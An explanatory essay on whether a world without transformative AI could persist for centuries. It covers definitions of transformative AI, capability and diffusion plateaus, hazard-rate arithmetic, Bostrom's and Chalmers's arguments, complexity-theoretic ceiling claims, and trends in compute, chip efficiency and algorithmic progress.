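# Can a world without transformative AI last for centuries?

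## What does it mean for AI to settle short of transformation?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who write about it mostly disagree over when it will come and whether it will do good or harm. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe a more basic disagreement over whether AI will transform society at all. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". They think the two camps disagree less about the technology itself than about how technology has changed in the past and is likely to change in the future.

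If the sceptics are right, at least for a long time, the world enters a plateau, a lasting period in which people use AI but it does not become transformative. That could happen because researchers run out of workable ideas, governments forbid further work, or people adopt the technology very slowly. Some plateaus might be permanent and others only long delays, depending largely on what holds them in place and what could end them.

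### What counts as transformative

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it two definitions. The short one is AI that brings on a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. The long one lists three ways for AI to qualify:

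- AI could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or that earned over half of the world's wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

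Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. A system that could do most jobs as cheaply as people would meet the long definition even if hardly anyone used it, but it would meet the short one only if people used it widely enough to change how the world works. The short definition is the relevant one for plateaus, because a plateau depends on whether the world changes.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by what a machine can do, regardless of its effects. Karnofsky, using Wikipedia's wording, describes AGI as a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Transformative AI is a looser category than either. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that analyses the scientific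 literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, while lacking many other human abilities. AI could therefore transform the world without reaching AGI. So predicting a plateau is a stronger claim than predicting that AGI will not arrive, because it also requires that no narrower system transforms the world.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that her threshold is a tenfold rise in the speed of economic growth. The economy now doubles roughly every 25 years, and with transformative AI it would double every two and a half. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives her threshold as world output growing by about 20 to 30% a year. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser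 (2019) charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. People usually credit the third industrial revolution to the computer, so AI could matter as much as the computer has and still fall short of transformation.

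Muehlhauser suggests that the full effect of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, even though most of it had yet to happen. Similarly, a quiet few decades after an advance in AI could be the early part of a transformation, and people living through them might mistake them for a plateau.

### Two kinds of plateau

In a *capability plateau*, AI systems stop getting better. In a *diffusion plateau*, they keep getting better while the world changes only slowly, for instance because firms and public bodies are slow to reorganise their work around AI.

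One reason to expect a capability plateau is that individual technologies tend to level off. Fisher and Severini describe how the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a committed transformationalist, accepts that each technology grows exponentially for a while and then flattens into an S-shaped curve. But Kurzweil expects a new technology with a steeper curve to take over each time, so that progress as a whole continues. For capabilities to plateau, present methods would have to level off with nothing to replace them, or some authority would have to stop people from looking for replacements.

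A diffusion plateau can happen without any technical limit. Cotra, in conversation with Filan, pictured a transformative model as "replicated everywhere, used everywhere", and during a diffusion plateau that kind of spread does not happen. Test scores would keep rising, and the plateau would show up in economic statistics, with the economy still taking about 25 years to double.

The two kinds of plateau would also end differently. Researchers could end a capability plateau by finding a better method or getting far more computing power. A diffusion plateau would end once prices, rules or habits had changed enough for people to use existing capabilities. If capabilities stopped rising at a level already sufficient for transformation, wider use might still bring it about.

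Things would keep changing under either kind. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) notes that futures that stay close to the status quo need not involve total stasis. If the best AI models stopped improving tomorrow, users would keep finding new things to do with the models they had, and legislators, courts and schools would keep adjusting to them. Cheaper and more open models would probably keep catching up for a while. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) now scores about the same as the best closed models of six or seven months ago, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The 11 November issue (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser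 for about $1,000 each.

Ordinary growth also adds up. An economy that doubles every 25 years is 256 times as large after two centuries, and a world that rich would differ greatly from the present one. Whether it could be called a continuation of the status quo is a matter of interpretation. But by Cotra's standard, AI would not have been transformative if growth had stayed at its old pace throughout.

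### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI capabilities are still rising, and a plateau that began now would start from a high level. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single scale. In October Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on it, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. By 11 November Bogaart and colleagues were reporting a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is above what the trend before Astra would have predicted for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских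 задач* (2026). The amount of new AI computing capacity that comes into service each quarter is also doubling about every nine months.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time that humans typically take over tasks which a model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that in early 2026 the longest measured horizon rose from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart. She does not take the 12-hour figure literally, since METR had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving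 rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The same month, METR published a study of Anthropic's own research. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration is due to AI itself (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Outsiders cannot fully check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

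Critics dispute how much these numbers mean. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his first point, since in October its agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But that share was up from 23% in March, so progress had not stalled. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. A post on the Effective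 Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, goes further and argues that benchmarks may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. Even a ranking would reveal a stall, however, because new models would stop beating old ones, and so far they have not. If AI is near a ceiling, judgment is a likely place for it to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful.

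### End state or long wait

In the board game ludo, a piece can leave its starting yard only when the player throws a six. About one wait in 38 lasts more than 20 turns, but a six eventually comes. The yard is a transient state, meaning a state that is left with probability one, however long that takes. The home square at the end of the track is an absorbing state, which a piece never leaves once it has entered. If the die had no six, the yard would be absorbing too, but for the first 20 turns the board would look the same as if the player were unlucky.

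A plateau's hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate covers both the arrival of transformative AI and a catastrophe that destroys the civilisation using AI, since either would end the plateau.

Take 1,000 imaginary plateaus with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year. After one year about 995 are left. The second year ends 0.5% of those 995, which leaves about 990, and every later year removes the same share of a smaller number. The share that survives for *t* years is

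S(t) = exp(−ht)

where exp(−ht) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −ht. For 200 years at 0.5%, ht is 0.005 × 200 = 1, and S is 1/e, or about 0.37. Roughly 37% of such plateaus outlast 200 years. Half of them have ended by year 139, and fewer than one in 100 reach year 1,000. The 0.5% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured such a rate.

The formula assumes that *h* stays the same for ever. If it does, and is above zero, S(t) shrinks towards zero, and the plateau is transient no matter how small *h* is. A plateau has a real chance of lasting for ever only if *h* is zero or falls so quickly that the yearly chances add up to a finite total. Bostrom (2009) states much the same condition in *The Future of Humanity*, where he writes that a pattern of civilisations repeatedly collapsing and recovering will break with probability one unless the chance of a break shrinks to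 zero fast enough.

An AI plateau could be permanent or only a long wait. It is permanent only if something reduces the yearly chance of leaving it to zero and keeps it there, such as a ban that nobody can evade or repeal, or a loss of knowledge that nobody can reverse. If some small chance persists each year, the plateau will eventually end, and a modest amount of continuing research might be enough to maintain that chance. How long a plateau has already lasted is weak evidence of which kind it is, because a plateau with a constant 0.01% chance of ending each year is certain to end eventually but still has a 98% chance of lasting two centuries.

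## Must a technology that is possible eventually be built?

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity*, is one reason to doubt that the yearly chance of leaving a plateau could shrink to zero while research continues. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Here "possible" means consistent with the laws of physics and the available materials, and "technology" means any useful know-how that people can pass on, including language, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors.

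Bostrom compares the capabilities humanity could obtain to the space inside a large box, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where someone pours the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, it eventually fills the box. Similarly, funding decisions can affect which capabilities come first without affecting which ones people end up with. If funders neglect a technology, researchers may reach the same capability by another route, or general improvements in instruments and theory may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

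Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with long plateaus. It has no deadline, so a wait of 10,000 years would not refute it. It also concerns only what people are able to do, and Bostrom notes that they may obtain a capability and never use it. A diffusion plateau could therefore last forever even if he is right. The conjecture covers only important capabilities. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, gives a broader version that covers every capability the laws of physics allow. A single trivial gadget that nobody ever made would refute that version.

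Bostrom describes two ways his conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard for people ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though they continue other research. He also allows that the conjecture could be broadly right with a few exceptions. If advanced AI were one of them, that would be enough for an AI plateau.

### Physical limits and hard problems

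In the same paper, Bostrom asks what could make civilisation level off permanently before it reaches a "posthuman condition", his term for a level of technology or wealth that radically changes human life. He considers that reaching it might be physically impossible or too difficult, or that people might collectively decide to stop. He rejects the first two explanations, which concern the technology itself. The third is a matter of politics.

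Bostrom rejects the idea that posthuman forms of organisation are physically impossible, because the known laws of physics seem to permit them and he sees no fundamental obstacle to the technologies that would produce them. Researchers can sometimes establish that a device is possible long before anyone can build it, by using physical laws and computer simulations to work out how it would behave. Bostrom concedes that this method does not always give a clear answer. For AI, the existence of human brains is more direct evidence of possibility.

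Bostrom distinguishes between problems that people can divide into feasible steps and problems that they cannot. A technology that needs a great many hard steps will take a long time to develop, but it can still be built if each step is feasible. Difficulty could hold civilisation back permanently only if every route ran through enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that engineers could neither build by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts.

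How long an invention takes can depend heavily on whether engineers can test its parts separately. Suppose a machine has 50 parts, and each attempt at a part has an even chance of working. If engineers can test the parts one by one, each part takes two attempts on average, and the whole machine takes about 100. If they can test only the finished machine, all 50 parts have to work at once, which takes 2⁵⁰ attempts on average, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At one attempt a second, that is roughly 36 million years. The yearly chance of success would still be above zero, so the plateau would be transient in the strict sense, but some catastrophe would very probably end it before anyone built the machine.

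A few writers have argued that complexity creates barriers of this kind. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that efforts to make complex systems safer often backfire, because every added safeguard is one more thing that can go wrong. Hiring more guards, for example, raises the chance that an attacker can recruit one of them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software development had run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom finds these arguments problematic, and adds that a barrier in one field would not be enough, since biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI would all have to hit one. He also considers a barrier in social organisation, like the one in Joseph Tainter's theory that societies collapse when adding complexity is no longer worthwhile. But he doubts that the relevant technologies require a much more complex society than the present one.

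Bostrom's point about other fields is less helpful when the question is only about AI. If AI hit a permanent barrier and biotechnology did not, humanity might still reach a posthuman condition, but AI would not have transformed the world. An AI plateau therefore requires fewer barriers than the plateau Bostrom describes. So far, though, AI development can be divided into steps. Developers train a model, test it, change the method and train another, and they can sell the intermediate versions. The models are also useful despite making many mistakes, whereas Bostrom's barrier depends on systems that tolerate none.

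### The human brain as a working example

The philosopher David Chalmers's claim is narrower than Bostrom's conjecture and has a time limit. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human "before long, absent defeaters", by which he means within centuries. He thought this conservative, since others had predicted it within decades. The statistician I. J. Good, for instance, wrote in 1965 that he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had yet come close to finding the right algorithms.

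Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacities to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He does not count everything that would stop AI as a defeater, because then his claim would be true by definition. If people lack the ability to build human-level AI, no defeater is involved and his claim is false. He admits that the line is blurry, since a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the ability.

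Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom predicts advanced AI if a nuclear war ends all research. They differ if research in general continues but nobody ever wants to build advanced AI. This would be a counterexample to Bostrom's conjecture but not to Chalmers's claim, which is about ability and allows for disinclination. If Chalmers is right, a permanent plateau must result from what happens to people or what they choose.

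His main argument starts from the premise that the brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey physical laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. Such an emulation would count as AI, so people will create AI unless something stops them.

Critics have attacked each step. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that no computational machine could emulate human thought. But Chalmers points out that, on both Penrose's and Dreyfus's views, the brain may still work mechanically, in Penrose's case through quantum processes that follow no algorithm.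 If it does, people could build artificial systems that use the same processes, and Chalmers's argument does not require these to be ordinary computers.

John Searle objects that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. This seems right when the question is whether a plateau can last, because a machine that did the work of a scientist would change the world whether or not it understood anything. The objection Chalmers takes most seriously is that something non-physical affects how the brain behaves and cannot be copied. He sees little evidence for it but does not regard the matter as settled.

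He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. This objection is stronger than it may seem, because intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its presence on Earth is little evidence of how likely it was to evolve. The argument from emulation avoids this weakness because there are now billions of brains that people can study, however lucky the brain's origin may have been.

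Chalmers also argues that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence within decades, as machines design better machines. Thorstad (2022) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such arguments rest on implausible assumptions about growth. A plateau could end even if Thorstad is right, because AI could transform the world without ever improving itself.

### Several routes

Human-level intelligence is physically possible, since the brain produces it, but any particular method of reproducing it might fail. Chalmers names several. Programmers could write an AI directly, though he doubts this will work. Researchers could use machine learning, which produced today's leading models, or evolve programs through variation and selection. They could also emulate a brain neuron by neuron.

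Bostrom describes how that last method, which he calls uploading, would work. Technicians would slice a preserved brain and scan it with powerful microscopes. Software would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a large computer would run the whole structure. Better scanning and more computing power can make up for a poor understanding of the brain, and vice versa. If uploading worked, it would almost certainly be transformative, because anyone with enough hardware could copy a skilled worker in minutes or hours.

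Brain emulation is far behind machine learning. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, cites two forecasters who called simulating a worm's nervous system a simple task that remained out of reach. The worm researchers usually study has about 300 neurons. Mapping has gone faster than simulation. In 2024 a large collaboration published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 another published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how individual neurons behave, so it is not itself an emulation.

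Still, brain emulation looks like a problem that researchers can work on in parts. They can map small brains before large ones and test models of one type of neuron at a time. Emulation might take a very long time, but if every other method failed, later generations could keep working on it.

Biological enhancement is a less direct route. Chalmers suggests that people might raise their intelligence through genetics, drugs, surgery, education or implants. He counts people as artificial if their cognitive systems include implants or other non-biological parts, but purely biological enhancement would not be AI. It could still end an AI plateau, since more capable researchers would have a better chance of solving problems that earlier researchers could not. Chalmers expects it to be at best a first stage, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may also set limits.

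Having several routes makes success more likely only to the extent that the routes can fail separately. Suppose machine learning, emulation and enhancement each have a 30% chance of being a permanent dead end. If those chances are independent, all three fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If there is also a 10% chance of an obstacle that blocks every route, such as a limit on how well humans can engineer minds of any kind, the chance of complete failure rises to about 12%, most of it from the shared obstacle. The figures are made up, but similar ones would show the same pattern. The best way to argue for a permanent technical ceiling is therefore to look for one cause that affects every route.

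### Claims to have proved a ceiling

The most ambitious attempt to find such a cause comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow explosively with the complexity of the situations the AI must handle. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and so that human-like AI is possible in principle, but argue that this does not make it achievable in practice. If they are right, human-level AI may face the kind of difficulty that Bostrom said would refute his conjecture.

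The thought experiment is about an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can collect error-free examples of what humans do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, below some maximum size, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If *n* is the length of the description of a situation, the margin over chance can be as small as 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, but the probability of success must not be negligible.

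The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets sample inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either a short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara that no efficient method can solve the puzzle for all possible samples.

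If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could feed it the puzzle's samples, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as human behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, they would know that a perfect short program existed. If repeated runs never beat chance, they would conclude that none did. The learning method would then have solved a puzzle that no efficient method can solve, so the paper concludes that no such learning method exists. It infers that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

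*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. The puzzle is hard because the samples can follow almost any pattern, including patterns chosen to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is far more regular. Chess players, for example, almost always make legal moves. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle, which would not be a contradiction. In Guerzhoy's view, van Rooij and colleagues proved only that some patterns are impossible to learn efficiently, which computer scientists already knew.

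Guerzhoy supports this with an example. If human behaviour in the proof were replaced with the task of sorting pictures by whether they are darker or lighter than a given average brightness, the mathematics would be unchanged, and the proof would imply that no machine can learn this task, which is false. He claims only that nobody has proved human-level AI to be unachievable, not that it is achievable. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and an argument that this particular pattern is hard to learn. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original.

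Even without the gap, the theorem would be limited in scope. It concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, and a brain scan provides different information. It also takes human likeness as the goal, but transformative AI could be quite unlike a person. For example, a system that designed better drugs and materials would be judged by whether they worked.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues from the existence of the brain against intractability claims more generally. If physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language, and producing such beings is intractable, then either their emergence was an exponentially unlikely event that people observe only because they are its result, or P = NP. The latter means that a huge class of problems that look intractable have efficient solutions. Most computer scientists doubt that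 P = NP, but nobody has disproved it, and Guerzhoy would sooner believe it than accept such an unlikely event. These two options are not quite exhaustive, because intractability is about how the required computation grows as problems get larger. It sets no minimum amount of computation for a brain of one particular size, and evolution had billions of years.

The same paper sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they involve. Some critics hold that no computer could produce human-level language, or that doing so would take impossibly long. Others hold that language models cannot represent what is needed, or that producing language is not computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments amount to the claim that language models could not learn the skill from a feasible amount of data. That may well be true of a given type of model, but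 it would support a permanent plateau only if it were also true of every method anyone might devise later.

### Possible, but never worth the cost

Bostrom's conjecture would also fail if people could build a technology but never found it worthwhile. An essay in The Gradient gives examples of feasible technologies that people have left largely unused. In 1954 enthusiasts hoped that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but its share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s. When the essay was published, the United States had a ban on commercial supersonic flight in its airspace, and London's Underground still had well-paid drivers, although the technology to replace some or all of them had existed for decades.

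Engineers had already built the technology in all of these cases, so the cases do not contradict the conjecture, which covers only what people can do. They are better evidence that a diffusion plateau can last a long time. The relevant case for a capability plateau would be a system so expensive that nobody ever built it.

Judgments about what is too expensive can quickly become outdated. The essay quoted an industry analyst's view that increasing the computing power behind AI models another tenfold would take hundreds of billions of dollars in hardware and was "not practical". Three years later, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the capital spending that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned for the year at about $725 billion. That money pays for much more than training one model, but it shows how much companies will spend when they expect a return.

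AI would stay uneconomic for ever only if its cost always exceeded the value of its work. Suppose that transformative AI were possible today but cost 1,000 times what its work was worth. If the cost fell by 5% a year, AI would break even after about 135 years. If it fell by 1% a year, that would take nearly 700 years. Rising wages would also narrow the gap by making human labour, the alternative to AI, more expensive. If wages doubled every 25 years and the cost of AI stayed the same, the gap would close in about 250 years.

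However, rising wages could also make AI more expensive, because people build and run the machines. The essay describes how the same thing has happened in health care and education, where productivity has grown slowly and prices have risen relative to those of factory goods. If the cost of AI rose as fast as wages, economic growth would not close the gap, and only better chips and algorithms could.

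## Would algorithms, chips and science keep advancing without ever-growing investment?

Better chips and algorithms could eventually make AI cheaper than the labour it replaces, and companies are paying for both out of rapidly growing budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, estimates that the cost of training leading language models is growing 3.5-fold a year. This cannot go on for long. At that rate, if a model cost $1 billion to train today, its successor in ten years would cost more than $250 trillion, over twice what the world produces in a year. The prospects for a lasting plateau therefore depend on how much progress would continue once spending growth slows.

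### Where recent progress came from

Since 2020, developers have increased the computation used to train their best language models about fivefold each year. Spending has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these multiply to about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the observed total. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

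Algorithmic progress, the third source, lets developers reach a given capability with less computation. Researchers usually express it as a multiplier, so a method that halves the computation a model needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

Nobody knows this multiplier well. A well-known study that Anson Ho co-wrote put it at 3 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. Ho later reviewed the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own best guess is about 10, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The multiplier is hard to measure because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them. There is also very little public data on post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text.

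The three factors multiply, so comparing their logarithms is a fair way to divide the credit. If algorithms improve threefold a year, spending accounts for about 46% of recent progress, better value from chips for 14% and algorithms for 40%. If algorithms improve tenfold, the shares are 32%, 10% and 58%. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that more computing power and better software each contributed half of recent progress, which lies between these two cases.

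If spending stopped growing tomorrow, companies would still spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and each year's money would buy better chips. At the recent rate of improvement, a training run on a fixed budget would use about seven times as much computation after five years, compared with about 3,000 times as much if the present trend continued. Developers could postpone this slowdown by giving training a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this would keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

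### How much better chips can get

Chips may also eventually stop improving. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the most calculations per joule of energy that a chip could ever perform using CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's processors.

A CMOS chip uses energy mainly to switch its transistors and to charge the wires between them. Switching energy has a lower limit because, by Landauer's principle, any operation that irreversibly discards information releases a minimum amount of heat. A transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times that minimum to hold a bit reliably. The wires have no such clear limit, so Ho and colleagues estimated how short they could become and how low the voltage could go. They then simulated many random combinations of plausible values. Their central estimate is that chips could become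 about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the energy efficiency of the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement takes about 18 years, with a range of 13 to 24 years. Counting from the launch of Nvidia's H100 in 2022, the gains would run out around 2040 on the central estimate.

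The limit on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computation can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free, computation would be only about 11 times cheaper, because the electricity bill would remain. If chips also became 200 times as efficient, computation would be roughly 2,000 times cheaper at the same electricity price. At 49% a year, that gain would take about 19 years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows for a 100,000-fold gain, partly because electricity in the model falls to a tenth of its present price. Even that gain would take only about 29 years. Once computation reached its lowest price, a fixed budget would buy the same amount of it every year.

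That holds only if nobody replaces CMOS. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out reversible chips, which recover energy that ordinary chips lose as heat, as well as analog chips, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explores one family of alternatives, which use sparse signals and keep memory close to computation, somewhat as the brain does. The energy per operation has fallen from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a trillionth of a joule in modern accelerators, and the paper argues that further gains will need new devices and materials.

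The final limits on computing power are much further away. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months beyond 2250. Another calculation, by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, puts the limit at about 600 years. Chips could therefore stall around 2040 and start improving again a century later, if people were still working on the alternatives.

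### Algorithms also need chips

Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms may depend on larger training runs, so algorithms might not keep improving at the present rate if computing power stopped growing.

An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made the first stage of training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by removing important innovations from small models one at a time. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others they found in the literature explained less than another tenfold. Together, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far below the estimated 22,000-fold.

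Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as models get larger. The study compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. Extending the same trend to the largest runs of recent years gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a later adjustment to the balance between model size and training data. If this is right, a world that had invented the Transformer but never built larger computers would have gained little from it.

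The extrapolation is bold because it goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Ho also points to another explanation, that developers have become much better at choosing and creating training data, which can help without larger training runs. Capabilities rose in the year before his essay even though training compute grew little, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year when data and training size are held fixed. That is much slower than most other estimates, but it would still double efficiency about every year and a half.

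Progress is faster when the goal is to match what a stronger model can already do. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models running on consumer hardware match leading performance within a year.

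Part of this catching up relies on distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation cannot make a small model better than the best model available to copy, so these gains would eventually run out if the frontier stopped advancing. Cheaper copies could still help end a diffusion plateau, and they would make a ban harder to enforce. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged (2026)*, smaller developers keep catching up in the long run unless the progress shared by the whole field falls to zero.

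### Forecasts of a slowdown

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated what would happen to METR's time horizons if computing power grew more slowly. They assumed that algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, not on the number of researchers. Further improvements may get harder to find as algorithms improve, so developers would need more and more experiments to keep the same pace.

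In this model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those plans, the model projects that AI will reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend simply continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

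One assumption behind the forecast was checked on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built in several sizes with much the same methods. Time horizons rose with training compute in nearly the same way in both, although the gains shrank somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for shrinking gains made the forecast delays longer. The data end in 2025, and time horizons have risen faster since then. The forecast also assumes there will be no software boom in which AI researchers overcome a shortage of chips.

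The same rule gives a rough estimate for constant spending. If computing power grew only through better chips, by 1.49-fold a year instead of 5-fold, its exponential growth rate would be about a quarter of what it is now. The time horizon, which METR found doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, would then double about every 28 months, which is much slower but far from a plateau.

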